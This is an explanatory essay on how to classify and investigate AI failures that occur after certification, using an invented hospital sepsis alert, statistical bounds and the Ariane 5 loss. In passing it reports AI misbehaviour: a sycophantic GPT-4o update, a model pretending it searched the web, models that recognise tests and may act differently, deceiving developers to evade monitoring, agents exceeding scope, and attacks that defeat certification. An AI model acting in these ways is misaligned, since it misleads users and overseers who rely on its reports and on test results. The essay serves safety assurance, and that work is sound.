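# Classifying and investigating AI failures that occur after certification

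## Certification and the kinds of failure that can follow it

Certifying an artificial intelligence (AI) system means approving it, based on recorded evidence, before people rely on it. The approval may come from a government agency, an outside assessor or the company that built the system. An approved system can still fail in use, sometimes even though the people who approved it made no mistake. Staff may use it on a kind of case that nobody tested. The population it serves may change, or its maker may update it. The system may break a rule under the same conditions its approvers had in mind. The meaning of a database field may also change while its name and format stay the same.

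The right repair depends on which of these happened. If a hospital tool harms a child because its developers tested it only on adults, the hospital can stop using it on children or ask for a new test that includes them. Monitoring adult patients more closely would not protect the next child. Investigators therefore try to establish how a failure relates to the approval, which requires knowing what the approval covered. For this purpose, a *certificate* is any recorded approval of an AI system before use, together with the limits on what it covers. A regulator's letter and a company's signed internal release memo both count.

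### What approval consists of

Approvers draw on five kinds of evidence and procedure, and they often combine them.

A *formal proof* uses logic to show that a system has a stated property for every input in a stated set, so it can rule out exceptions. The proof holds only for the system and surroundings it describes. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of AI systems that control robots and other machines, states this limit explicitly and gives ordinary examples of broken assumptions, such as sensors that drift, messages that arrive late, and brakes that are weaker than the planner assumed.

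*Statistical testing* runs the system on a sample of cases to estimate, within a margin of error, how often it is right on similar cases. The usefulness of the estimate depends largely on where the cases come from. A simulated test is only as realistic as the simulator, and a physical trial covers only the situations that arise during it.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a *safety case* as a documented, structured argument, supported by evidence, that a whole system is safe enough for a particular use. The method comes from industries such as aviation, rail and nuclear power. Its writers state a claim, such as that a model cannot carry out some harmful task, then give the evidence and explain how it supports the claim. Both proofs and test results can serve as evidence, and the written reasoning lets a regulator find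 any step that is unconvincing.

*Conformity assessment* checks whether a system meets the requirements of a law or standard. Passing is reassuring only if those requirements suit the system, and Jacobs and colleagues doubt that they always do. The European Union's AI Act relies on procedures from other product legislation, and in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* they argue that its risk classification neglects risks specific to AI as a result.

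A company's *release sign-off* can show that the people in charge judged the results good enough by the company's own standard, but that standard can miss problems. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, released by OpenAI in April 2025, that caused the model to flatter its users. OpenAI later wrote that its changes had looked beneficial individually but may have caused the problem in combination.

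### The five things a certificate fixes

Whatever its form, a certificate fixes five things, and it fixes them whether or not anybody wrote them down.

One limit on a certificate is the *configuration* it covers, meaning the exact version of the model and the software, settings and equipment around it. Some schemes apply this limit very strictly. Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of IT products, ties each certificate to named versions and configurations. A certificate for version 1.0 does not apply to version 1.0.1, according to the CC Users Forum's *What happens when a certified product changes?*, though the scheme has a separate process for carrying assurance over to changed products. This limit is harder to respect with AI because many applications run on a language model that another company hosts. As Lee and colleagues point out, that company may update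 the model without notice. The application's owner then cannot freeze the configuration that the assessors saw.

A certificate also specifies the *approved conditions*, meaning the inputs, users, places and tasks to which its claim applies. Engineers of automated cars call these the operational design domain; a car might be approved to drive itself only on motorways in daylight. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, proposed extending the idea to AI in general. She was concerned that general-purpose models have so many possible applications that nobody can evaluate their risk without first setting a boundary. Without one, an investigator also cannot determine after an incident whether the system was used outside its approved conditions.

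The other three parts are easier to see in an actual approval. In April 2024 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 2024) approved the Sepsis ImmunoScore, software that estimates a hospital patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening condition in which an infection damages the body's organs. The FDA's decision summary, which Innolitics' *Sepsis ImmunoScore* page reproduces, describes a locked algorithm with up to 22 inputs. The conditions limit its use to patients for whom a doctor suspects sepsis and has ordered a blood culture. The summary also warns that the developers did not evaluate the tool in anyone under 18 or validate it for intensive care or labour wards.

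A certification also depends on the *properties or rules checked*. For the ImmunoScore, the main property was that the share of patients with sepsis should rise from each of four risk categories to the next. A second measure was the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than one without it. The developers had set a goal of 0.75 and reached 0.81, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.76 to 0.86. A rule also forbids users to treat the tool's output as the sole basis for a diagnosis. An approval gives little assurance about properties that nobody examined. ISO/IEC, the international standards bodies, warn in a draft of their standard for evaluating IT security that an evaluation is meaningful only for the properties and methods it used.

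*Meanings* are the part that approvers most easily leave unwritten. No single blood test settles whether a patient has sepsis. In the ImmunoScore study, three physicians read each patient's record and applied Sepsis-3, a published definition that requires an infection, organ dysfunction, and a causal link from the infection to the dysfunction. The developers also had to decide when doctors had begun to suspect sepsis, and they used the time of the first blood culture order. Every performance figure in the approval depends on such choices. The figure of 0.81 measures performance against Sepsis-3 as those physicians applied it, so a hospital that adopted another definition would need further evidence before relying on that number.

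Certifications also differ in their *period of validity*. According to the European Commission's *Article 44* page, certificates under the AI Act last at most five years for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws, and at most four years for uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk. A provider can obtain an extension after a re-assessment. The FDA order for the ImmunoScore has no end date, but the manufacturer must keep measuring performance in real use, look for the sources of any change since validation, and tell users how well the tool currently performs.

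The list of five is a synthesis, and other sources divide the subject differently. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* ties every claim of trustworthiness to a configuration, a range of tasks, a physical body, an environment, an authority structure (who may command or stop the machine) and a body of evidence. It does not list meanings and time separately. An investigation into what went wrong after approval needs separate entries for them, because both can change while everything else stays the same.

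### An invented sepsis alert

Suppose a hospital approves a sepsis alert for its emergency department. The alert reads each patient's electronic record and notifies staff when it finds signs of sepsis. In April 2026 the FDA (2026) cleared a device of this kind from the company Bayesian Health. Company officials quoted in CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis* call it the first such AI device to detect sepsis before a clinician suspects it. According to the same report, each hour of delay in treatment can cut survival by 8%. The hospital, its alert and all the figures that follow are made up.

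| Part of the certificate | What the hospital approved |
|---|---|
| Configuration | Version 4.1 of the alert |
| Approved conditions | Adult patients in the emergency department |
| Properties and rules | Sensitivity of at least 85% and specificity of at least 90%; a clinician reviews each alert within 30 minutes |
| Meanings | "Antibiotic time" is the time at which a doctor ordered the drug |
| Period of validity | One year |

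Sensitivity is the share of patients with sepsis whom the alert flags. Specificity is the share of patients without sepsis whom it does not flag. Suppose the hospital tested version 4.1 on 1,000 adults, of whom 100 had sepsis, and the alert only just met both requirements. It flagged 85 of the 100 patients with sepsis and missed 15. It also wrongly flagged 90 (10%) of the 900 patients without sepsis. Staff received 175 alerts, and a little under half of them were correct.

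### What "valid when issued" means

A *valid certificate* is one whose evidence supported its claim, within its stated limits, on the day it was issued. It does not guarantee the outcome for any particular patient or what happens after that day.

The invented hospital approved an alert that may miss up to 15 in every 100 patients with sepsis. If the alert misses somebody in its second month, that alone does not show that the approval was unsound. The miss may be a *residual failure*, a failure of a kind and frequency that the certificate allowed for. Real approvals also allow for such failures. Innolitics reports that in the ImmunoScore study, seven of the 232 patients in the lowest risk category had sepsis (3%, with a confidence interval up to about 6%). The FDA's reviewers were concerned that such patients might get treatment late. They found that none of the seven had died in hospital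 and that as a group they had fared better than the septic patients overall. The reviewers approved the tool knowing that it would sometimes rate a septic patient as low risk.

A certificate that was correct when issued can also stop applying to the system it covers, because developers update models, environments change, and components interact in combinations that no one tested. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), a research agenda for physical machines that learned models help to control, argues that certification based only on a snapshot from before deployment therefore suits such systems badly. It proposes recording, next to each safety claim, the assumptions under which its evidence holds, so that engineers can monitor those assumptions during use. Without such a record, an investigator has to reconstruct the assumptions after harm has occurred.

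### Incidents and near misses

The most widely used definition of an AI incident comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, describe it as an event, or a series of events, in which the "development, use or malfunction" of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to harm. They admit four kinds of harm:

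- injury or other harm to people's health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

An event that "could plausibly lead" to such harm is an AI hazard, and the paper counts near misses as hazards. The OECD's experts spent more than 18 months on these definitions, according to *Name it to tame it*, the OECD's introduction to them. They left each jurisdiction free to decide how much to include.

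An *incident* is an event in which an AI system's use or malfunction led to harm, and a *near miss* is one in which it could plausibly have led to harm. These definitions can omit "development" because harm done while building a system comes before certification. In the OECD's reading, "use" includes misuse and use outside the system's intended purposes, so a hospital that uses a tool designed for adults on children and harms one of them has had an incident, even if the software worked as designed.

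Other bodies define incidents differently. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the main definitions and finds two groups. The OECD and the AI Act count only harm that has occurred. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, also counts near harm, and California's law on frontier models covers some conduct that has hurt nobody yet, such as a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring. Classifying near misses separately from incidents, but studying both, avoids most of the difficulty. If a nurse notices that the alert has scored a child, ignores the score and calls a doctor in time, the hospital has had a near miss with the same cause as if nobody had noticed.

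### Sorting failures by the part that stopped matching

Each class below corresponds to a part of the certificate that no longer matches what happens in the hospital. We assume in each case that the certificate was valid when the hospital issued it.

A *boundary breach* is an incident in which the system operated outside its approved conditions or permitted scope. For example, on a crowded night a clerk registers a nine-year-old girl in the adult emergency department, and the alert scores her. The score is low, and she gets antibiotics hours late. Neither the software nor the hospital's usual patients have changed, but the alert was approved only for adults. The certificate is still as valid for adults as it was before the incident, but it was never based on evidence about children.

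*Drift* is a change after approval in the data, the world or the deployed system that weakens the certificate's claim. It can happen even when every patient is within the certificate's limits. Suppose a nearby walk-in clinic closes and its patients, mostly with minor complaints, start coming to the emergency department. They are adults and emergency patients, so the certificate covers them. But sepsis is now rarer, affecting 20 in every 1,000 patients, compared with 100 in every 1,000 in the test sample. If sensitivity and specificity are unchanged, the alert now flags 17 of the 20 patients with sepsis and 98 of the 980 without it. Staff used to see about one false alert for each true one, and now they see nearly six. After some weeks, a tired doctor reviews a true alert within the half hour, takes it for another false one and dismisses it. Every figure in the certificate still holds, but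 the figures were useful because of the earlier mix of patients, which the hospital had taken for granted and never wrote down.

Drift can also happen inside the hospital's own computers. A technician loads version 4.2 of the alert during routine maintenance, without approval, and two days later it gives no warning for a patient with sepsis. The configuration no longer matches the one the hospital has evidence for, which is version 4.1. Version 4.2 may well be better, and version 4.1 might have missed the same patient. How much of the evidence carries over depends on what the update changed. In the terms of *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, a new component that keeps its agreed interface with the rest of the system may need only a local check, while a change in how the parts divide the work can invalidate several claims at once.

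A *rule violation* is an incident in which the system broke a law, policy or instruction while inside its approved conditions. For example, version 4.1 of the alert correctly flags a 58-year-old man. Twelve minutes later the record shows the alert as closed, though no clinician has reviewed it, and he goes untreated until the next morning. The patient, version and data were all as approved, but the system broke the rule that a clinician reviews each alert within 30 minutes. "System" here includes the working routine as well as the software, because the certificate covered both, and it was the routine that failed. The investigation has to determine whether the software closed the alert by itself or a person dismissed it.

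A *semantic change* is a change after approval in what a data field, label, term or rule means, while its form stays the same. Version 4.1 treats a recent antibiotic order as a sign that a doctor suspects infection, and raises the patient's score. After an upgrade, the hospital's records system starts sending the time a nurse administered the drug instead of the time a doctor ordered it. The field is still called "antibiotic time" and still holds a correctly formatted time of day. About 70 minutes pass between order and dose in this hospital, so the alert now receives the signal about 70 minutes later than before. One patient's score stays below the threshold, and the emergency team reaches her more than an hour late. A check for missing or impossible values would not detect the change. It helps to distinguish semantic change from other drift because the patients and their treatment stay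 the same, and only the relation between the record and the event changes.

The period of validity has no failure class of its own. If the alert is still running after its year of validity ends, the first question about an incident is whether any certified claim still applied.

These classes are a working scheme that no standards body has adopted. Sidhu and colleagues find that the field has yet to develop any standardised classification of AI incidents. Most existing schemes sort incidents by other criteria, such as technical cause or resulting harm. The AI Incident Database hosts several of them, on the assumption that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently, and nobody has applied any one of them to the whole database. The classes used here sort failures by their relation to a certificate, so they cannot be applied to a system that nobody approved, and if an approval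 was vague, the classification can be no more precise than the approval.

Some events will fit more than one category. The technician's loading of version 4.2 counts as drift under the definitions, even though it broke a hospital rule about software changes, because the alert itself broke no rule and the harm came through a changed configuration. Other cases are less clear. Ezell and colleagues sort the causes of incidents with AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors. They accept that the boundaries between these categories are unclear, and advise analysts to choose whichever category best points to a fix. That is sensible when the aim is prevention, but it works less well when a hospital has to decide what to approve again, because two investigators who each pick the most helpful label could lead it to re-test different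 things. Investigators therefore need an agreed order in which to ask their questions.

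## Checking whether the certificate was valid and still applied

Before looking for anything that changed, an investigator has to establish whether the certificate was valid and covered the case. The investigator first checks whether the original evidence supported the claim on the day of issue. If it did not, there is no baseline from which the system could have departed. The next check is whether the inputs and actions in the incident fell within the approved conditions. The investigator compares the number of failures with the number the certificate allowed for last, because cases outside the approved conditions do not belong in that count.

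### Evidence that looked better than it was

A result can look favourable even when required evidence is missing. In *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, Tan (2026) analysed a section of wing spar, the main beam of an aircraft wing, partly with AI tools and with every acceptance rule fixed beforehand. The calculated stresses looked good, but the rules also required evidence of convergence, meaning that the answer stops changing as the computer model gets finer. For some criteria that evidence was insufficient, so Tan recorded no pass on them and referred them to an engineer's judgement. An investigator can apply the same rule in retrospect. If a release memo records a pass without the evidence that the company's own rules required, the certificate was not valid, even if the number in it later turns out to be right.

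Tests also mislead when they differ from real use in ways that nobody noticed. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, measured the size of this error for OpenAI's chat models. They had each new model write the next reply in real conversations with an earlier model, counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the replies, and compared those rates with the rates in real use after release. The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low. It predicted that in 1.7 of every 100,000 conversations the model would use the browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web, and the real rate was 35.2.

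Someone who saw only those two numbers might conclude that users had started asking for different things. Williams and colleagues could check this because they also reran the released model on its own conversations inside the test environment. Most of the large errors came from differences between that environment and the real one. If the two had matched perfectly, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. The gap was there on the first day, so searching for later changes would not have explained it. Investigators should therefore look at the earliest records of use, though a few weeks of records may not be enough, because the rate of a typical kind of misbehaviour varied more within one model's time in service than from one model to the next.

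Models can also often tell a test from real use. A detector built on GPT-5.2 labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts from every conventional test suite as tests, but labelled only 5.38% of real conversations that way. If a model acts differently when it detects a test, the measured rate may not hold in real use.

### Assumptions behind a proof

A theorem about a system has the form "if these assumptions hold, the system has this property". If the proof is correct but the system lacked the property during an incident, at least one assumption was false at that moment. The investigator therefore checks each assumption against the facts at the time of the incident.

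Suppose engineers prove that a driverless shuttle travelling at 7 metres per second always stops before hitting an obstacle. They assume that its sensors detect obstacles 10 metres away, that the command reaches the brakes within 0.05 seconds, and that the brakes slow the shuttle by at least 3 metres per second every second. The shuttle covers 0.35 metres before braking starts and 8.2 metres while braking, so it stops with almost 1.5 metres to spare. One morning it hits a bollard. The log shows that it detected the bollard at 10 metres and braked on time, but slowed by only 2.1 metres per second every second, which makes the stopping distance 12 metres. The proof is still correct, but it did not apply that morning because the braking assumption was false. The collision's class depends on why that assumption failed. It was a boundary breach if the road was wet and the certificate covered only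 dry roads, or drift if the brakes had worn down since approval.

A certificate can depend on assumptions so basic that nobody lists them. Programs that verify neural networks typically prove that every input within a small distance of a given one receives the same label. They treat the network as a function on exact numbers, but a deployed network rounds at each step, so its result can depend on the number format and the order of the additions. For example, computing 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ from left to right gives 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, proved that a verifier can be right about the exact network and wrong about the deployed one. They then built networks that misbehave only in a particular computing environment, and every verifier they tested missed the bad behaviour. Because they designed these networks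 to deceive, the result doesn't show how often ordinary rounding overturns a verified label. The hardware and number format in use at the time of the incident still belong on the list of assumptions to check.

A proof that a program is correct also assumes, without listing it, that the software underneath the program works. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes fuzzing a version of the compression library zlib that its makers had proved correct in Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically. Fuzzing means running a program on enormous numbers of odd inputs until something breaks. It exposed a buffer overflow, a memory error that attackers can often exploit, in the support code that Lean programs run on. Bowne and Spindler (2026), in *Formally Verified Code*, report two bugs in 105 million runs, both outside the code that the proof covered.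 This is good evidence for the proof, but a user whose machine crashed would still have had a genuine incident.

The proof checker can also be wrong. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug in all stable versions of Lean up to 4.33.1 that made a bogus, very short proof of the theorem appear correct. A corrected version exists, so investigators can easily check any certificate that relies on an older one by running the proof again. If the proof passes, the evidence was sound all along. If it fails, the certificate was never valid, and investigators can stop looking for a later cause.

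A correct proof, correctly checked, may still concern the wrong statement. Tan separates the soundness of a checker from the fidelity of the formal statement to what people actually require, and points out that signing off a formal statement does not prove that it captures the requirement. For example, a proof might show that the hospital's sepsis alert always notifies a nurse within a minute, where "notifies" formally means that a message reaches the pager server. If the pagers are switched off one night, the theorem still holds but no nurse receives the alert. That flaw existed when the certificate was issued, unlike one introduced when someone weakens the statement afterwards. Systems that rewrite themselves add a further difficulty. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues that no general algorithm can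 tell whether a proved property will survive the next rewrite.

### Inside or outside the approved conditions

Investigators can tell a boundary breach from a residual failure only if the approved conditions are written so that they can be checked against records. The ImmunoScore's approval is a good model because it requires a blood culture order along with a doctor's suspicion of sepsis. The suspicion is hard to verify, but the order is recorded with a time.

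Other fields write their conditions differently. Tan has engineers declare a "valid-input domain" for each piece of work, which records their assumptions about units, where the data came from and whether it is consistent with earlier steps. Every guarantee is then conditional on that domain. For a car's automatic brakes, Levy and Perl (2026) propose in *Bounding the Black Box* that the domain be defined by disturbances to the camera image, such as glare, lens scratches and sensor noise.

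To check whether a case fell within the certificate's conditions, investigators identify the log entry and the point in time that settle each condition. In the invented hospital example, the date of birth in the nine-year-old girl's record and the time the alert scored her are enough to show that she was outside the conditions. This check takes minutes if the hospital stored the inputs that the alert received. If it stored only the score, investigators have to reconstruct the inputs from a record that staff may have corrected since. Showing that she was outside the conditions also does not prove that this caused the harm, because the alert might have missed an adult with the same readings.

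If a certificate's conditions are vague, even excellent logs can't settle whether it applied. The hospital approved its alert for "adult patients in the emergency department". That doesn't make clear whether the approval covers a boy of 17 whom staff treat on the adult side, or a woman of 60 whom a doctor has admitted to a ward but who is still in the emergency department because no bed is free. The logs give the boy's age and the woman's location exactly, but without a rule for such patients, two careful investigators could answer differently without either making a mistake. They should enter "undecided" and ask the hospital to amend the conditions.

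The investigator should judge the case against the written conditions as they stood on the day of the incident. Any case that fails will differ in some respect from the test cases, so an investigator who could reinterpret the conditions afterwards could classify almost every failure as a breach and blame the user. Suppliers have an interest in that outcome. If a case meets the written conditions but looks nothing like the test sample, the fault lies in the evidence, which was not enough to support the conditions the approvers wrote.

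The same test applies to actions. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) audits 22 published incidents in which AI agents acted or tried to act outside their permitted scope. It counts an action as out of scope if it addresses a resource outside the set the operator approved, whatever the agent's intent.

### Ariane 5

A well-documented boundary breach in software, the loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket, involved no AI. On 4 June 1996 the rocket veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds into its launch sequence. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Ariane 501 Inquiry Board, 1996) traces the failure to the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's position and movement and whose software came almost unchanged from Ariane 4. A value related to horizontal velocity grew too large for the format the software was converting it to.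 The software treated this as a hardware fault and shut its computer down, as specified. The backup unit, running identical software, had stopped about 0.05 seconds earlier for the same reason. The main computer then read diagnostic data as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened.

Engineers had known that conversions of this kind could fail for seven variables, and they protected four. They left the other three unprotected to limit the load on the computer, reasoning that these values were physically limited or had a large margin of safety. For the value that failed, this was true on Ariane 4, whose path in the first 40 seconds could not push it over the limit, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times faster. The project had kept the function that needed the value for commonality with Ariane 4, though it had no purpose on Ariane 5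 after lift-off.

Nobody compared the assumption with the new trajectory, because reviewers would not have seen either one. The partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the unit's specification, which also stated no operating limits. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board concluded that a declared limit would have revealed the mismatch. A ground test with simulated flight signals would also have exposed the failure, but the large system simulations replaced the unit with a software simulation. After the loss, engineers ran the software with the real trajectory and reproduced the whole chain of events.

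The Ariane 5 loss involved two certificates, and only one was valid. The acceptance for Ariane 4 was sound, but the Ariane 5 flight lay outside it, which makes the loss a boundary breach. The evidence did not support Ariane 5's own qualification, because no test had put the unit through the new rocket's trajectory. These findings call for different remedies, and the board recommended both. It asked the project to make every restriction on the use of equipment explicit and to include trajectory data in specifications and test requirements. An AI developer who puts an approved model into a new product is in much the same position, and an investigator who considers only one of the two certificates will miss one of the remedies.

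### Comparing the failure count with the certificate

If the evidence was sound and the case fell inside the conditions, the failure may be one that the approvers accepted. Deciding this requires calculating what error rate the evidence rules out. Suppose the same invented hospital uses a program that copies drug doses from referral letters into patients' records. Before approving it, the hospital ran it on 3,000 letters drawn independently and at random, and found no wrong doses.

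If the program gets a share *p* of letters wrong, the chance that 3,000 letters all come out right is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. This chance is 5% when *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000), or about 0.1%. Any higher error rate would produce a clean test less than 5% of the time, so the hospital certifies with 95% confidence that at most 0.1% of letters go wrong. Tan gives the usual shortcut that the bound is roughly 3/*n* after *n* independent trials without a failure.

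Over the next year the program reads 20,000 letters. At the certified limit the hospital would expect 20 wrong doses, and it finds 24. Under the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare, independent events, the chance of 24 or more is about 0.21, so the count fits the certificate. If the hospital had found 31, the chance of a count at least that high would have been about 0.013, and the count would not have fit. With the usual 5% cut-off, the lowest count that does not fit is 29.

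The calculation shows that the error rate in use could be 0.1% or lower, but not whether it is the same as in the test. If it were the same, the 24 errors would be scattered at random over all 23,000 letters, and the chance that none of them fell among the 3,000 test letters would be (20/23)²⁴, or about 3.5%. The 24 errors are therefore compatible with the rate the hospital certified, but they are also weak evidence that something differs between test and use. An investigator who stops after finding that the errors are compatible with the certified rate can miss the early stage of a change.

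A misfit needs as much care. Thirty-one errors count against the combined claim that the rate in use is at most 0.1% and that errors occur independently. They do not show which part is wrong, and there are several candidates:

- The hospital was unlucky this year. Even at the certified limit, a count this high turns up about once in 75 years of such use.
- The hospital was lucky in the test. If the true rate had been 0.155% all along, which is 31 in 20,000, a clean run of 3,000 letters would still occur about 1% of the time.
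- The letters, the program or the standard for calling a dose wrong has changed since the test.
- The errors come in clusters. If 15 of them trace back to one clinic's letter template, the hospital has seen far fewer than 31 independent events.

A lucky test is awkward to classify because the certificate is valid even though its bound is false. A 95% method is allowed to produce a false bound up to one time in twenty, and the evidence still supported the claim at the stated confidence. Looking for a change would then waste time. Investigators can check whether the test was lucky by running the approved version on a fresh random sample of the original kind of letter. If the true error rate is 0.155%, another 3,000 letters should produce four or five errors.

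Clusters in the original test can also make its error bound too low. If the 3,000 test letters were 300 different letters in ten near-identical copies each, the bound is closer to 1% than to 0.1%, and 200 errors in 20,000 letters would be consistent with it. It is worth checking for this early because it changes every later calculation.

None of this classifies a single failure, because one wrong dose looks the same whether it is one of the 20 that the hospital accepted or the first sign of a new fault. An investigator labels a failure "residual" by elimination, when the case lay inside the conditions, the count fits and no change has turned up. The failure must also be of the kind that the hospital tested for. If the program files a correct dose under the wrong patient, the 0.1% does not apply, because the test counted wrong doses. The label also does not mean that the hospital must accept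 the harm. If 20 wrong doses a year are too many, the hospital set the wrong limit. Setting it was a decision about acceptable risk, which no statistical method could have made for the hospital.

### What statistical certificates can and cannot bound

Levy and Perl want to base regulation on bounds of this sort. In their scheme, a regulator sets an acceptable failure probability and the range of input variations it covers. The developer then creates many slightly altered copies of each test input and records the network's highest confidence in any wrong answer for each copy. Fitting a bell curve to those values gives an estimate of how often the network would choose a wrong answer. The developer averages these estimates over many inputs and adds a margin for sampling error. Because the method uses near misses as well as failures, it can estimate rates too low to observe directly.

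The method assumes that the values follow a bell curve. On small networks, where an exact calculation is possible, the estimates came within 1% of the truth. For language models given text with random typing errors, the values often did not follow a bell curve. The estimates were still within 0.17 percentage points in one exhaustive comparison, but Levy and Perl accept that the method cannot give a formal certificate without the bell curve. Their main illustration, an automatic emergency brake with a target of one failure in a billion hours, is a proof of concept with no measured result. Their method seems unable to reach that target, because Hoeffding's inequality, which they use for the sampling margin, needs about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images to bring the margin down to one in a billion at 99% confidence.

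They also write that testing the deployed system again under the same limits "either confirms or defeats the original certificate", but a re-test alone can't settle that question for an investigation. A failed re-test is a reason to stop relying on the certificate now. It counts against the original certificate only if the system and the inputs haven't changed since certification, and even then chance may have made either test's result misleading.

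All of these bounds concern kinds of failure that somebody thought to count. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, bound the chance that the next use will produce a kind of failure that testing has not yet shown. Unlike an ordinary 95% bound, theirs stays valid however often the developer looks at it and whenever testing stops. They applied it to about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents, whose failures they sorted into 538 kinds. On average, testing had to run for 3,045 sessions before the method could certify, with 95% confidence, that fewer than one session in ten would show a new kind of failure. Needing that much testing for such a modest guarantee shows how varied the failures of these agents are.

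The guarantee requires independent test cases from a fixed distribution that matches later use or differs from it in a known way. It also requires a reliable rule for what counts as new. It doesn't account for how harmful a failure is. Li and colleagues point out that if harm has no upper limit, sampling cannot bound the expected harm from events too rare to appear in any sample. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophe that occurs once in 10 million conversations, which will probably not appear in a simulation of 1 million.

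One of their theorems also helps after an incident. As long as the system and its uses stay the same, the chance of meeting a new kind of failure can only fall as more kinds are found. If new kinds start to appear faster, by more than chance would explain, then either the system or its uses have changed or staff have begun to classify failures differently.

A harder limit applies when someone is trying to defeat the test. Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, considers an attacker who interferes with a system only after it is certified. During the assessment the system behaves exactly like an untouched one, so no test can tell them apart. Singh proves that the average number of extra failures is then at least *H*(*v* − *p*)(1 − *γ*), where *H* is the number of unchecked uses after approval, *v* is the failure rate under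 attack, *p* is the normal failure rate, and 1 − *γ* is the lowest probability that the test certifies an untouched system. With 1,000 unchecked uses, failure rates of 50% under attack and 1% normally, and a test that passes at least 95% of untouched systems, the bound is about 465 extra failures. A stricter test lowers this figure only if it also rejects more untouched systems.

The theorem assumes that the attacker can see when certification happens and keeps access afterwards, that nobody can withdraw the certificate, and that nobody inspects the system later. It does not estimate how common such attackers are. It matters for interpreting the records because this attack would make the failure rate jump right after approval, with the same version and the same kind of input. A test environment that differs from real use, as in OpenAI's forecasts, produces the same pattern. Rerunning the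 system under the original test conditions will not distinguish the two causes, since the system would behave well there in either case.

Dropping the assumption that the certificate is final does help. Singh proves that if a monitor keeps watching outcomes and can permanently stop the system, the number of failures above an agreed reference rate grows roughly with the square root of the number of uses. Without the monitor, it could grow in proportion to the number of uses. The monitor needs trustworthy records of outcomes, and it cannot undo harm done before it raises the alarm. In simulated deployments of 24 tasks each, against an attacker who knew the monitor's rule, it cut violations from 12 to 3.81 on average. Part of that reduction came from stopping early, as the systems completed only about half of their tasks.

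## Drift in the data and the world

Once an investigator has established that the certificate was valid, that the case fell within the approved conditions, and that failures are more frequent than the certificate allowed, the next step is to look for something that changed after approval. The system may have changed, for instance through an unannounced update from its supplier. But an unchanged model can also perform worse because it is now used on different patients, or because the same symptoms have come to indicate a different disease.

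### Three kinds of statistical drift

Statisticians describe the cases that a model meets by a joint distribution, written P(*x*, *y*). For a sepsis alert, *x* is a patient's inputs, such as temperature and blood results, and *y* is the true outcome, meaning whether the patient has sepsis. The rules of probability allow two ways of splitting the joint distribution:

P(*x*, *y*) = P(*x*) × P(*y* | *x*) = P(*y*) × P(*x* | *y*)

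P(*x*) is the frequency of each set of inputs, and P(*y*) is the frequency of each outcome. P(*y* | *x*) is the probability of an outcome given a patient's inputs.

*Covariate shift* is a change in P(*x*) while P(*y* | *x*) stays the same. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, give the example of a city hospital that takes over rural practices and so admits a different mix of patients. If this is pure covariate shift, a patient with given readings is as likely to have sepsis as before, but some readings have become more common. A sepsis model's overall error rate can rise or fall, depending on how well it handles the patients who have become more common.

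*Label shift* is a change in P(*y*) while P(*x* | *y*) stays the same. For example, sepsis becomes rarer or more common, but septic patients have the same readings as before. Both covariate shift and label shift can change how often a model errs (*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, 2024).

*Concept drift* is a change in P(*y* | *x*), so the same readings carry a different risk. Finlayson and colleagues' *Supplement to "The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence"* gives the example of statins, drugs that lower cholesterol. As more people took them, a heart disease model trained on older data no longer predicted patients' risk accurately.

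One event can cause several kinds of drift at once. When a celebrity's diagnosis sends worried people with few symptoms to be tested, the inputs change and the disease becomes rarer among those tested. The definitions also overlap. By Bayes' theorem, label shift changes P(*y* | *x*) too, because patients with the same symptoms are less likely to have a disease when it becomes rarer. But label shift multiplies every patient's odds by the same factor, so a single correction to the predicted risks is enough. It is useful to keep the name "concept drift" for changes in P(*y* | *x*) that no single factor can correct.

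Inputs arrive with every case, so a hospital can detect covariate shift without knowing any true outcomes. Label shift also changes the inputs, since fewer septic patients means fewer readings typical of sepsis. But if concept drift changes P(*y* | *x*) and leaves P(*x*) the same, no method that works from inputs alone can detect it. Detecting it requires true outcomes, which often come late. A bank that predicts which borrowers will default within 12 months has to wait 12 months to find out, as du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023) explain in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*. Banks therefore monitor the inputs in the meantime.

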